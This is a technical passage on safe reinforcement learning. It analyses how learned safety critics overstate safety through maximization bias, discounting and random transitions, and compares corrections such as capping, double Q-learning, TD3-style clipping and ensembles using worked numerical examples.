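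Suppose a car is in an icy lane that slopes down to a drop, and each of its four actions takes it one step closer. The margin is 0.5 everywhere in the lane, and the state at the end has a true value of −0.15. The safety critic is a network that scores the four actions in each state. The errors in these scores are independent, with a standard deviation of about 0.019, so the maximum score in each state is too high by b = 0.02 on average.

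In the last state, the scores are right on average but their maximum is 0.02 too high. One step earlier, the target multiplies this by γ, so the error is γb. All four actions there inherit the same error, which therefore doesn't affect which of them has the highest score, but their independent errors add another 0.02 to the maximum. Two steps before the end, the error is γ(γb + b). As long as the cap has no effect, the error h steps before the hazard is

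b(γ + γ² + … + γ^h)

With γ = 0.99 and h = 10, this is about 0.19. The table compares it with the exact solution of the discounted equation.

| Steps before the hazard | Exact discounted score | Accumulated error | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.144 | +0.020 | −0.124 |
| 3 | −0.131 | +0.059 | −0.072 |
| 6 | −0.112 | +0.116 | +0.004 |
| 10 | −0.088 | +0.189 | +0.101 |
| 20 | −0.032 | +0.361 | +0.329 |

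Every state in the lane has an undiscounted value of −0.15, since the car always ends up at the drop. Discounting raises the exact scores with distance from the drop, and they turn positive 27 steps out. With the bias, the average learned score is positive at six steps. A filter using the exact critic would block the car from entering lanes up to 26 steps long, while one using the biased critic would block only lanes of five steps or fewer.

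If the errors in different states are independent, the learned score ten steps out has a standard deviation of about 0.04 across data sets. The bias is 0.19, so the score is too high for almost every data set. The bias grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, analysed a similar one-way chain for sums of rewards, with a fixed policy to leave out the maximum. They found that the error in the first state is the discounted sum of the errors in all later states, and that its variance adds up along the chain. They also point out that overestimation is larger at the start of long trajectories. In a safety critic, this is where a system heading towards a hazard still has the most ways to avoid it. Thrun and Schwartz likewise found that longer paths require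 more accuracy. For Q-learning with five actions and a reward only at the goal, the approximator's error must stay below about 0.065 when the goal is 10 steps away and below 0.0056 when it is 100 steps away.

*Safe Score Matching* shows that if no score is wrong by more than ε, the only unsafe actions and states that can pass as safe are those whose true value is within ε of zero. In a ten-step lane, ε would have to be at least 0.19 just to cover the average errors. The exact scores in the table's first four rows are all within 0.19 of zero, so the result does not rule out a wrong verdict on any of them. The paper assumes such an ε and does not show how to obtain it.

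### Where the build-up stops

The error in the corridor grows only because the lowest margin is still ahead. Along a fixed sequence of states, the value at the state with the lowest remaining margin equals that margin, g. The true next score there is at least g, so taking the minimum with g removes the upward error, and the error starts to build up again from that state. For a car that circles a track forever, the error in each state therefore comes only from the steps up to the narrowest point ahead. Sums of rewards have no such point, which is why the overestimate in the roulette experiment could keep compounding.

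Random transitions can remove this protection. Suppose a car is on an icy ledge with a margin of 0.5. Each of its four actions keeps it on the ledge with probability 0.99 and sends it into a failure state worth −1 with probability 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the exact score of each action is −0.25. This is below the margin, so the cap never takes effect in the exact solution.

Suppose the log contains 100 transitions for each action. Any one action has no recorded slide with probability 0.37, and at least one of the four has none with probability 0.84. An action with no recorded slide appears to keep the car on the ledge forever, so the critic converges to a score of 0.5 for it, the full margin. With 500 transitions per action, the ledge still gets a non-negative score in about 41% of logs, compared with 12% if there were only one action. The recorded slide frequencies are correct on average for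 every action, but the maximum selects the action that by chance has the lowest recorded frequency, and the loop multiplies the effect of that error.

### The general bound

The size of this multiplication follows from the contraction property. Suppose one update that starts from the exact scores gives results that are wrong by at most γb in any state. Let e be the largest error after convergence. By contraction, the next state passes on an error of at most γe. Then e ≤ γb + γe, and so

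e ≤ γb/(1−γ)

The bound also holds for the form that averages before capping, for which Rao and colleagues prove the contraction under a fixed policy.

The bound is exact on the ledge. If the critic starts from the exact scores, one update with the records of an action that never slid raises that action's score by only about 0.0075. Dividing this by 1−γ = 0.01 gives 0.75, the full distance from −0.25 to 0.5.

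In the corridor, the bound is far too loose. With b = 0.02 and γ = 0.99 it is 1.98, ten times the error at ten steps. A sum of h terms only comes close to this limit when h is several times 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps here, and the cap limits the error well before that. The learned score cannot rise above 0.5, and the exact discounted score also climbs towards 0.5 with distance, so the error peaks at about 0.49 some 28 steps out and then shrinks. The bound is also loose when only a few states are noisy, because it assumes the largest b everywhere, and when the noise affects states where the present margin is already the worst. The bound is useless once it exceeds the range of possible margins, which happens easily, since raising γ to 0.999 to reduce the optimism that discounting introduces increases the bound to almost 20.

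### Tighter caps and longer targets

A program can also cap M at the next state's margin, because no exact score in a state s' can exceed g(s'). *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) studies the general idea for sums of rewards, in a version of Q-learning with a smoothed maximum. It proves that clipping every update to valid upper and lower limits on the true values leaves the final solution unchanged. In its tabular experiments, clipping also sped up learning, including in mazes with random transitions. An earlier paper, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023), reports that estimates exceeded the upper limit in many tabular problems, and these are errors that clipping can correct.

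In the corridor, the extra cap sets the score at the drop to its known margin of −0.15. This removes one of the ten terms and reduces the error ten steps out from 0.19 to 0.17. The other nine terms remain because their next states have a margin of 0.5, which is too high for the cap to lower their scores. On the ledge, the cap changes nothing, because it removes only scores that the margins rule out, and a good margin does not rule out a safe score for a doomed state.

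A program can also shorten the chain of estimates. *λ-Reachability* argues that one-step safety targets pass on approximation errors because they repeatedly use the critic's own estimates. Its targets instead use the worst margin recorded over a random number of steps and, with some probability, the critic's estimate of the state reached. The number of steps averages 100 before truncation in the main setting. In a ten-step corridor, about 90% of such targets would include the drop and so directly contradict the positive scores further up the corridor. In tests on humanoid robots, the method located the boundary of the safe set and estimated margins more accurately than one-step learning.

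These tests evaluated a fixed policy, so the targets contained no maximum over actions. A critic that scores the best possible behaviour cannot use long recordings as freely. If the recorded driver went over the edge from a state where braking would have saved the car, the worst recorded margin is too low an estimate for that state. Replacing the recorded actions with the best ones requires the critic's estimates again, which brings back the maximum.

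## What a critic must satisfy to be a lower bound on safety

The cap limits maximization bias without removing it, so a critic needs some further correction. But a correction can shrink the average error and still leave a doomed state with a positive score. A safety filter therefore needs a lower bound on safety, an estimate that doesn't exceed the true value. The meaning of "lower bound" depends on how often the bound holds, where it holds, which policy's behaviour it describes, and whether the "true value" measures safety at all.

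### Low on average, or low with stated confidence

A method may guarantee that each action's estimate is too low on average over repeated data sets, but the highest of those estimates can still be too high on average. In the four-action state from earlier sections, every action is worth −0.05 and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the designer subtracts 0.05 from every estimate, each is too low by 0.05 on average. The highest of the four still averages +0.003, and in half of all data sets at least one action gets a non-negative score.

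A bound with stated confidence applies to the estimate from the designer's one data set. With 95% confidence, for example, the estimate is at or below the true value in at least 95% of the data sets that could have arisen. In the rest it may be too high by any amount, so the designer has to choose a failure rate that is acceptable for the application.

The confidence level must also hold for all the estimates at once. If each of four independent estimates has a 95% probability of being at or below its true value, the probability that all four are is about 81%. With 1,000 state-action pairs at the same 95% level, about 50 estimates would be too high, and taking the maximum tends to select those.

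### At every action, or averaged over a policy

Some bounds hold only for an average over actions. Suppose the recorded drivers in the four-action state took three of the actions equally often and never took the fourth. A critic scores the three at −0.30 and the fourth at +0.10. Averaged over the drivers' choices, the score is −0.30, which is below the true value of −0.05. But a filter checks each action separately, so it would let the car take the fourth.

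Averages over states hide errors in the same way. If a critic is too low by 0.1 in 99 states and too high by 1 in the hundredth, it is too low by 0.089 on average, but the low values in the other 99 states don't protect a system that enters the hundredth. Test results are limited too. Rao and colleagues ran their learned controller 1,500 times in each of 11 simulated environments with an adversarial disturbance, and the average cost of safety violations was at most 0.03. That is good evidence about the states those runs visited, but it doesn't bound the critic's error in any particular state.

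### The best policy, or the one that runs

The critic's equation assumes that the system acts as safely as possible from the next step on, but the real system follows its own learned scores and may act less safely. A score can therefore be a valid lower bound for the best policy and still overestimate the safety margin the system achieves. Suppose braking takes the car into a bend, where steering inwards keeps a margin of 0.5 and steering outwards takes the car over the edge, with a margin of −1. The critic scores braking at 0.4, steering inwards at −1.5 and steering outwards at −1.2, all below the best policy's true values of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A filter using these scores allows the braking. In the bend, both scores are negative, so the filter chooses the higher one and steers the car over the edge, which gives braking an actual margin of −1 instead of at least 0.4.

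Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, measured such gaps by training critics for tasks in which a system must reach a target without failing on the way, then simulating the policies that followed the critics' scores. The rate of false successes, where the critic predicted success and the policy failed, was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. The systems had no random transitions, so learning error alone produced these false successes. Hsu and colleagues point out that a simulated run, by contrast, gives an accurate value for the available policy, even when a better policy exists.

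### The exact solution can score a dangerous action as safe

Even a critic that solves its equation exactly may overstate safety, because the equation averages margins. Suppose the present margin is 1 and an action leads to a next state worth +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%. The average is 0.8, so the critic scores the action as safe although it leads to failure 10% of the time. Averaging before or after capping gives the same result here, since neither outcome exceeds the cap. If the car had to survive six such transitions in a row, the undiscounted score of the first would still be +0.06, although the car would fail 47% of the time.

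More generally, if the good outcome is worth a and the bad one −b, the average is positive whenever the probability of the bad one is below a/(a+b). This threshold depends on how the designer scores failure. If the bad outcome counted as −10 instead of −1, the same 10% risk would give an average of −0.1, and the filter would block the action. Increasing b lowers the tolerated risk, but no finite b brings it to zero.

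Multiplying all margins by the same constant does not help either. The convergence theorems of Rao and colleagues require scaling the margins up by a large factor, but this scales their safety equation too, so 0.8 becomes 0.8 times that factor and stays positive. Their safety guarantee depends on the separate assumption described in the first section, and the 90/10 action violates that assumption if a safe action is also available in the same state.

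Averaging after capping has a further defect when the danger lies more than one step ahead. Suppose a car with a margin of 0.1 moves with certainty to a state with a margin of 1, and from there to a state worth either +1 or −0.6 with equal probability. Without discounting, the middle state has a value of 0.2, so the first state has a value of min{0.1, 0.2} = 0.1. However, the car's worst margin is 0.1 in half the runs and −0.6 in the other half, which averages −0.25. The first state's value is higher because the cap applies to a next-state value that is already an average over later outcomes, in which the good runs have offset the bad ones. The exact solution is therefore at or above the average worst margin, and a lower bound on that solution can still exceed the average worst margin.

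### Discounting is optimistic for staying safe

The discount adds an error of its own, with or without randomness. Write x for the best next score. The discounted update gives (1−γ)g + γ min{g, x}, and the undiscounted one gives min{g, x}. The difference is

(1−γ)(g − min{g, x})

which is never negative. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 1 and a certain next value of −0.005, the discounted result is 0.01 − 0.00495 = +0.00505. The system is certain to fail, and the critic gives it a positive score.

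The error grows with distance from the hazard. If the margin stays at g for h steps and the system then reaches a state with value −d, the discounted score at the start is g − γ^h(g + d). This is positive once γ^h falls below g/(g + d), even if failure is certain. In the corridor of the previous section, raising γ to 0.999 increases the distance at which the exact score turns positive from 27 to 263 steps from the hazard, but the score still turns positive at some distance for any γ below 1.

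Hsu and colleagues nevertheless prove that their discounted solution is conservative for every γ. Their result holds because their task is to reach a target as well as to avoid failure. The discount acts like a chance that the episode stops at the current state. Stopping in an allowed state counts as success when the task is only to avoid failure, but stopping before the target counts as failure when the task is to reach it. In their convention a negative value means success, and the term for stopping is the larger of the target margin and the safety margin. Take an allowed state outside the target, with a target margin of 1, a safety margin of −1 and a next value of −0.005. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−0.005) = +0.00505, so the critic predicts failure where the system would narrowly succeed. In the safety example, the same numbers led the critic to predict safety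 where the system would fail.

Hsu and colleagues say that their guarantee distinguishes the reach-avoid equation from the earlier equation for safety alone. If a paper uses the safety equation of Fisac and colleagues, it is therefore wrong to describe the learned safe set as conservative because of discounting, since the effect is in the other direction.

*λ-Reachability* replaces γ in its multi-step targets with two parameters, one for stability (how often the target includes the critic's own estimate) and one for accuracy (how many recorded steps the target covers). When a target leaves out the critic's estimate, it substitutes the lowest possible cost, which is the safest value. The error that remains until the second parameter reaches its limit therefore still overstates safety.

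### Operators that keep the sign

Other recent work removes the discount's effect on the sign. El-Hajj and colleagues multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time and then take the extreme value, building on a value function from control theory. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign. They prove that their operator is a contraction whose only solution is this value function, for systems without randomness. They write it for reaching a target and state that the version for avoidance is analogous. In discrete steps, the avoidance version amounts to

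V(s) = min{g(s), γ max over a of V(s')}

With a margin of 1 and a next value of −0.005, this gives −0.00495, which has the right sign. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, get the same property from an ordinary discounted sum. The running cost is negative inside the target and zero outside it, so the sum is negative exactly when the system can reach the target. For avoidance, the failure set replaces the target and the controller maximises the sum. Standard reinforcement learning can then learn the value without a special update rule.

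With an unlimited horizon, these methods lose the positive margin. Let M be the largest value of any state in the discrete equation. The equation implies M ≤ γM, so M cannot be positive. Every state from which the system can stay safe has a value of 0, and every other state has a negative value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024) accordingly identifies the states where a system can remain forever as those with a discounted value of zero.

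This is useful under random transitions because, when the equation averages over next states, a good outcome contributes at most 0 and cannot offset a bad one. The 90/10 action now scores 0.99 × (0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 1) = −0.099, so the filter blocks it. In a system with finitely many states, a value of 0 means that some policy stays safe with probability one.

However, an exact sign gives little protection against noise. In the corridor, the correct score h steps before the drop is −0.15γ^h, which shrinks towards zero as h grows. If each maximum is too high by 0.02 on average, as before, the average learned score becomes positive eight steps from the drop, compared with six for the usual discounted equation. The correct score for safe states is exactly at the threshold, so any underestimate makes the filter block them.

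### Estimating the probability of failure

A test for safety with probability one may also reject nearly every state. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) divides states into those from which some policy stays inside the allowed region with probability one and those from which every policy has a positive chance of leaving. The first set might be empty on an icy road, where every manoeuvre carries some risk of a slide. The paper compares this set with the discounted approximation at several discount factors, including γ = 1, where the contraction guarantee no longer applies.

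Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this reason that safety in a random system cannot be a yes-or-no property. They replace the worst margin with the probability φ(s) that the system ever enters the failure set when it follows a given policy. This probability obeys the recursion for failure probabilities from the first section, with the policy's own actions in place of the safest ones. Averaging over random outcomes does not distort φ, because each run either contains a failure or does not. The 90/10 action has a failure probability of 0.1 whether the designer scores failure at −1 or −10, provided the system never fails after the good outcome. The probability of never failing, 1 − φ, follows the convention that larger is safer, so a lower bound on safety corresponds to an upper bound on φ.

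Discounting causes the same problem here as before. Without a discount, the recursion has more than one solution. For example, any constant between 0 and 1 satisfies it on a set of safe states that the system never leaves. A discount γ on E[φ(s')] makes the solution unique but too low. With γ = 0.99, a car that is certain to go over the edge after 100 steps gets a failure probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

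In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for random transitions and a fixed policy, the solution of their discounted equation, after a change of sign and scale, is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target without failing first. They call the bound overly conservative for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 100 steps would get a bound of 0.37. They divide by a factor that estimates the effect of the discount, but they derive this step from an approximation, so the proven bound applies only to the value before the division.

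A designer who knows some states where the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as a parked car, can use this asymmetry by treating safety as the task of reaching one of them. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value of this kind, which counts only runs that reach a base set before failing and gives more weight to earlier arrivals. For a fixed policy, this value is positive exactly when the undiscounted probability of safe arrival is positive. A positive value therefore shows only that safe arrival is possible, and any assurance beyond that has to come from the size of the value.

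A filter that uses failure probabilities also needs a limit on the risk allowed at each step. Each estimate assumes that the system will act safely afterwards, but the task controller may take another risk at the next step. If the filter allows an action with a 1% chance of failure at every step, the system has a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps.

### A condition that guarantees a lower bound

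Whichever safety equation the designer chooses, the same argument shows when an estimate lies below its exact solution. Let T be the operation that takes a critic and returns the right-hand side of the equation:

(TQ)(s,a) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ E[min{g(s), max over a' of Q(s',a')}]

T is monotone, which means that raising entries of Q never lowers an entry of TQ. The maximum, the cap, the average and multiplication by γ each preserve order, so their combination does too. T is still monotone if the average goes inside the cap.

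Suppose a critic satisfies Q ≤ TQ at every state and action, so that no score is higher than the update would make it. Applying T to both sides preserves the inequality and gives TQ ≤ T(TQ). Repeating this produces a rising sequence:

Q ≤ TQ ≤ T(TQ) ≤ …

Because T is a contraction, the sequence converges to the exact solution Q*, so Q ≤ Q*. The first section used the same reasoning to order the two ways of averaging.

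The condition also covers the policy that acts on the critic's own scores. Let π be the greedy policy, which always takes the action that Q scores highest, and let T_π be the update that uses π's action in the next state instead of the maximum. For this particular Q the two updates give the same result, because π's action is the one that attains the maximum. Hence Q ≤ T_πQ. Since T_π is also monotone and a contraction, repeating it leads to Q_π, the exact score of running π. Every policy's score is at most the best one, so

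Q ≤ Q_π ≤ Q*

The car in the bend shows why Q ≤ Q* alone is too weak. All the critic's scores were below the best policy's values, but braking had a score of 0.4 while the best score in the bend was −1.2. The update would have lowered braking's score far below 0.4, so the critic violated Q ≤ TQ.

For the greedy policy, it is enough that the condition holds for the greedy actions in a set of states that those actions never leave, because the updates for these states never use a score from outside the set.

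A filter runs a third policy, since it executes the task controller's action whenever that action's score is non-negative. Without randomness and with γ = 1, the condition keeps this policy safe too. If an executed action has a non-negative score, then min{g(s), max over a' of Q(s',a')} must also be non-negative. The current state is therefore allowed, and the next state has an action with a non-negative score, so the argument repeats at each step. With γ below 1, the best next score may fall to −(1−γ)g(s)/γ, which is about −0.01 for a margin of 1 and γ = 0.99. With random transitions, only an average over next states has to be non-negative. In both cases, the filter may reach a state where no action has a non-negative score, and the argument then fails.

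The same proof gives the direction of the discount error. In a system without randomness, the undiscounted solution Q₀ equals its own undiscounted update. The discounted update T is never lower than the undiscounted one, so Q₀ ≤ TQ₀ and therefore Q₀ ≤ Q*, where Q* is the discounted solution. Since Q* is at or above the true worst margin in every state, a negative score from an exact discounted critic means the true margin is also negative, but a positive score does not guarantee safety.

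For cost critics the inequality is reversed, and C ≥ TC guarantees that the critic never understates the cost. In both conventions, the condition does not ensure that the critic is useful. For example, a table with −100 everywhere satisfies Q ≤ TQ if no margin is below −100, but a filter using it would block every action.

### Why the maximum does no harm to lower bounds

If the estimate for every action in the next state is at or below that action's true value, no estimate can exceed the highest true value, so the highest estimate is a lower bound on the highest true value. In the four-action state, if all four estimates are at or below −0.05, so is their maximum, and the filter correctly treats the state as unsafe. The bound holds regardless of how noisy the estimates are, how many actions there are, or whether the errors are independent.

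The original estimates were unbiased, so with symmetric noise all four were at or below the truth in only one data set in sixteen. Removing the bias from the maximum would still not be enough, because an estimator that averaged exactly −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be non-negative in 31% of data sets. A correction has to provide simultaneous coverage, a high probability that the estimates for all actions are at or below their true values in the same data set. The maximum of such estimates is too low on average, and this bias reduces the system's freedom of movement.

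By the same reasoning, if the next state's scores are lower bounds, the exact update of the present score is also a lower bound. Maximising again one step earlier preserves the bound, so it carries backwards through successive updates.

The exact T contains the real transition probabilities, but a program only has access to recorded transitions. On the icy ledge from the previous section, a critic trained on a log without slides converges to 0.5 for an action that causes a slide once in 100 tries. This score satisfies Q = TQ if T uses the frequencies in the log. With the real probabilities, the update gives 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × (0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01) = 0.485, so the score violates the condition by only 0.015, but it exceeds the true value by 0.75. To establish the condition for the real system, a designer has to allow for what the log may have missed, for example with confidence widths, or check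 the finished critic against a model, as *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for a double integrator.

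## Double estimators, twin critics and ensembles

The maximum of noisy estimates is too high because the same errors affect both which action ranks highest and how high its score is. Double Q-learning, proposed by van Hasselt in 2010, keeps two tables of estimates. It picks the action with one table and scores it with the other, which is trained on different transitions. An error that makes an action rank highest in the first table then has no effect on the score the action gets.

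### The lemma and the safety target

Suppose the next state has m actions with true values q(1) to q(m). Let A(i) and B(i) be two unbiased estimates of each value, and let the A estimates be independent of the B estimates, for instance because someone divided the recorded transitions between them at random. Let c be the action with the highest A estimate. The lemma is

E[B(c)] ≤ max over i of q(i)

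To prove it, note that c depends only on the A estimates. Because these are independent of the B estimates, learning that action i won gives no information about the error in B(i), which therefore still averages q(i). Averaging over the possible winners gives

E[B(c)] = P(c = 1) q(1) + … + P(c = m) q(m)

This is a weighted average of the true values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if A always picks a truly best action.

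The double estimate can be further from the true value than the single estimate it replaces. Suppose steering is worth +0.05 and braking −0.05, and 16 transitions per action give estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate in a single table averages 0.070, which is 0.020 too high. Splitting the transitions evenly between two tables raises the standard deviation in each to 0.141, and braking then has the higher estimate in table A 31% of the time. The double estimate averages 0.019, which is 0.031 too low.

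For a safety critic, the target becomes

y = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), Q_B(s', argmax over a' of Q_A(s',a'))}

where argmax stands for the action with the highest score. The cap preserves the lemma. A capped score never exceeds g(s) and never exceeds the uncapped score, so its average is at most g(s) and at most E[B(c)]. It is therefore at most the correct capped score, min{g(s), max q}. This holds for each possible next state, so it also holds for the average over next states in the equation that averages after capping. The equation that averages before capping gives values at least as high, so the target is not too high on average for that equation either.

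### What a lower average buys

In the four-action state from earlier sections, every action is worth −0.05. If the 16 transitions per action are split into two halves, the double estimate averages exactly −0.05, because the actions are equally good and the choice between them doesn't affect the value. The maximum in a single table averaged +0.053. However, the double estimate has a standard deviation of 0.141, so it is still non-negative in 36% of data sets, compared with 77% for the single-table maximum. The correction therefore removes all of the bias but only about half of the false-safe scores.

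The gain is larger where errors build up over many steps. In the icy corridor that leads to a drop, a single network with a bias of 0.02 per step gave the state ten steps before the drop an average score of +0.10, and the score was positive for about 99% of data sets. If two networks with independent errors of the same size instead score the actions the other chooses, the average equals the exact discounted score of −0.088, with a standard deviation of about 0.058, and the score is positive for about 7% of data sets.

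The correction applies to the targets of earlier states, not to the scores that a safety filter reads in the current one. In his experiments, van Hasselt averaged the two tables to choose which action to execute. If a filter does this in the four-action state, the average of the two halves is the estimate from all 16 transitions, and at least one action gets a non-negative score in 77% of data sets, as before. If the filter reads only table B, this rises to 83%, because each score rests on half the data. To benefit, the filter would have to pick its candidate action with one table and check it with the other, and it would still pass an unsafe action 36% of the time. This is a much weaker safeguard than a lower bound with stated confidence at every action.

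### Two tables that learn from each other

The lemma assumes unbiased estimates, but double Q-learning builds each table from the other's estimates. Each new transition is used to update one table, chosen at random. Table A's target contains table B's score for the action that is best according to table A, and vice versa. Van Hasselt points out that the argument for a single estimate does not directly apply here, and proves separately that both tables converge to the correct values under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

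The main step of the proof shows that the gap between the tables closes. Let a* be the highest-scoring action in the next state s' under table A, and b* the highest-scoring under table B. The two targets use the scores Q_B(s',a*) and Q_A(s',b*). If Q_A(s',b*) is the larger, it is at most Q_A(s',a*), so the targets differ by at most γ times the difference between the tables at a*, and hence by at most γ times the largest gap anywhere. The other case is symmetrical. Van Hasselt proved this for sums of rewards, but the same step works with the safety target, because applying the cap to two scores preserves their order and never widens the gap between them.

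As with ordinary Q-learning, convergence requires endless new data. With a fixed log, the converged scores can be too high on average even though each update satisfies the lemma. On the icy ledge, where each action has a 1% chance of causing a slide and the exact score is −0.25, a single table with 100 recorded transitions per action gave the full margin of 0.5 in 84% of logs. Suppose a program instead splits the log into halves with 50 transitions per action and replays them until both tables converge. The top-scoring action in A usually has no slides in A's half, but it is scored using B's half, which contains at least one slide for that action 40% of the time. Both tables still settle at 0.5 if A's top action has no slides in B's half and B's top action has none in A's half, which happens in roughly 42% of logs.

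The converged score averages close to zero over all logs, well above −0.25, because of the feedback loop, through which a recorded slide frequency that is too low raises the score more than one that is equally too high lowers it. The score is 0.75 too high if the relevant halves contain no slide, but only about 0.25 too low if they contain one slide in 50, twice the true rate.

Double Q-learning can also settle at values that are too low. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and deterministic transitions. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 1.1 and returns to the same state, and another gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, where the reward is always 1. With γ = 0.99, staying in the first state is worth 110 and leaving it is worth 100. If every estimate gets a fresh random error between −1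 and 1 at each update, the value of the first state has three fixed points, where an update leaves it unchanged on average. These are 110, 101.159 and 100.162.

At the lowest one, the critic values the first state at 100.162, so staying appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, and leaving 100. The gap of 0.26 is small compared with the errors, so the action chosen from table A is staying only 62% of the time. The average score is then 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100, which is 100.162 again. Undervaluing the state makes the better action hard to recognise, and the resulting bad choices keep the state undervalued. On average, updates move an estimate that starts above the middle value up towards 110, and one that starts below it down towards 100.162.

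Ren and colleagues prove that, when the two sets of errors are independent, every fixed point of this kind is the true value of some partly random policy, so none can exceed the best policy's value. The argument carries over to the safety equation that averages after capping. It is consistent with the ledge example because their model draws new errors at every update, while a fixed log repeats the same ones. In a safety critic, a low fixed point would mean that the car has a safe way out that the critic does not reliably identify, so the filter intervenes too early.

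Their remedy is to compute another value estimate by planning on a simplified version of the problem and use it as a floor under the target. This is risky for a safety critic because a floor raises scores. The floor is harmless only if it is at or below the true value.

### Networks that share data

Neural networks rarely meet the lemma's independence condition, and the resulting bias can be calculated. Suppose all actions have the same true value and the errors of A and B are Gaussian, with the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ for the same action. The error in B is then ρ times the error in A plus a part that is independent of A. Choosing the action with the highest A estimate favours high A errors, and B's error for the chosen action is on average ρ times A's. The double estimate therefore has ρ times the single estimator's bias. In the four-action state, two critics trained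 on the same 16 transitions, with an error correlation of 0.9, would have a bias of 0.093 instead of a single critic's 0.103, and the average score would still be +0.043.

Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' adaptation of double Q-learning to deep networks, trains only one network. DQN already keeps a periodically refreshed copy of this main network, called the target network, to compute stable targets. Double DQN picks the action with the main network and scores it with the target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully separate choosing the action from scoring it. Just after a refresh, the two networks are identical, so the target is the ordinary maximum.

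Double DQN worked on the deterministic Atari games where DQN had overestimated action values. Its estimates were much closer to the returns that its final policy achieved, and learning was much more stable. The errors in those games came from the network and its training, and they changed from one refresh of the target network to the next. Errors from random transitions are more persistent. If a log contains no slide for some action, both networks learned from that log, so the target network cannot correct the mistake.

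Nagarajan and colleagues trained two networks that score each other's choices, as the original Double Q-learning algorithm does with tables but Double DQN does not. They also trained a variant in which a single network has two separate output layers. They tested both versions and Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. The games sometimes ignored the chosen action and repeated the previous one, which made the transitions random. At regular intervals during training, they let each agent play for 125,000 steps and compared its predicted values with the discounted returns that followed.

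Double DQN overestimated the most. The network with two output layers overestimated slightly less in most games, and the two separate networks overestimated far less and typically underestimated. The correlation formula predicts this order, because separate networks share the least. Both new versions also scored higher than Double DQN overall, although the results do not show that less overestimation caused the better play.

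Even the separate networks drew their training batches from one shared memory of transitions. On a subset of 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each network its own memory, which meets the lemma's condition more closely. Overestimation fell further and performance stayed about the same with two output layers, but performance was clearly worse in all except one game with two separate networks. When the researchers doubled the number of updates per game step, the value estimates of the separate networks diverged downwards in one game. A safety critic that diverged this way would block everything, so the agent would be safe but unable to do its task.

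### The smaller of two critics

For continuous actions such as steering angles, a program cannot compare every action. Instead it trains a second network, called the actor, to output the action that the critic scores highest. The actor replaces the explicit maximum, and the same bias returns because the actor moves towards actions whose scores are too high. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced TD3, an algorithm that trains two critics and puts the smaller of their two scores into the target. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another widely used algorithm, does the same. In a safety critic, the clipped target is

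y = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), Q₁(s',a'), Q₂(s',a')}

where a' is the actor's action in the next state. As Nagarajan and colleagues explain, this differs considerably from double Q-learning. Both critics score the same action, learn from the same batches and move towards the same target.

If the two critics had independent errors, clipping could only lower the double estimate, so the lemma would still hold. Suppose the actor in the four-action state always finds the best action according to critic 1, and each critic has eight transitions per action. The clipped score then averages −0.069, which is 0.019 lower than the double estimate's average. Clipping has little effect on the sign. The clipped score is non-negative only when both critics' scores are, which happens in 30% of data sets, while the double estimate is non-negative in 36%.

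The benefit mostly disappears when the critics share batches. If both critics use all 16 transitions and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the clipped score averages about +0.03, and if the critics agree exactly, clipping has no effect.

### The same code on a cost critic

For a critic that learns costs, the bias makes scores too low, so the cautious choice between two critics is the larger score. The target is then

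y = (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ max{ℓ(s), C₁(s',a'), C₂(s',a')}

TD3 and SAC code takes the minimum of two critics, which is correct for the reward critic. Copying this step to an added cost critic makes the bias worse, because the actor has already picked an action whose estimated cost was too low, and taking the minimum can lower that estimate further.

In the four-action state, the true cost of every action is now +0.05. The actor chooses the lowest of four noisy costs, and the program then takes the lower of that cost and one more independent estimate. The result is distributed like the lowest of five independent estimates. It averages −0.114, a safety score of +0.114, and wrongly marks the state as safe in 89% of data sets. In the table, larger values mean safer.

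| Estimate of the best next score (truth −0.05) | Average | State scored as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum in one table, 16 transitions per action | +0.053 | 77% |
| Double estimate, two halves of 8 | −0.050 | 36% |
| Clipped double estimate, two halves of 8 | −0.069 | 30% |
| Minimum copied to a cost critic, two halves of 8 | +0.114 | 89% |

The copied minimum is thus worse than no correction. The error is also hard to notice during training, because the critic's loss can be small and the agent may seem confident and efficient. Comparing the critic's predicted costs with the costs of simulated runs would reveal it.

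### Ensembles

An ensemble extends this method by taking the minimum over N critics instead of two. The minimum exceeds the true value only if all N scores do. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens with probability 1/2^N for a single action, however large the errors are. The probability is 25% for two critics and about 0.1% for ten. The minimum over truly independent critics would therefore be a lower bound on the true value with a known confidence.

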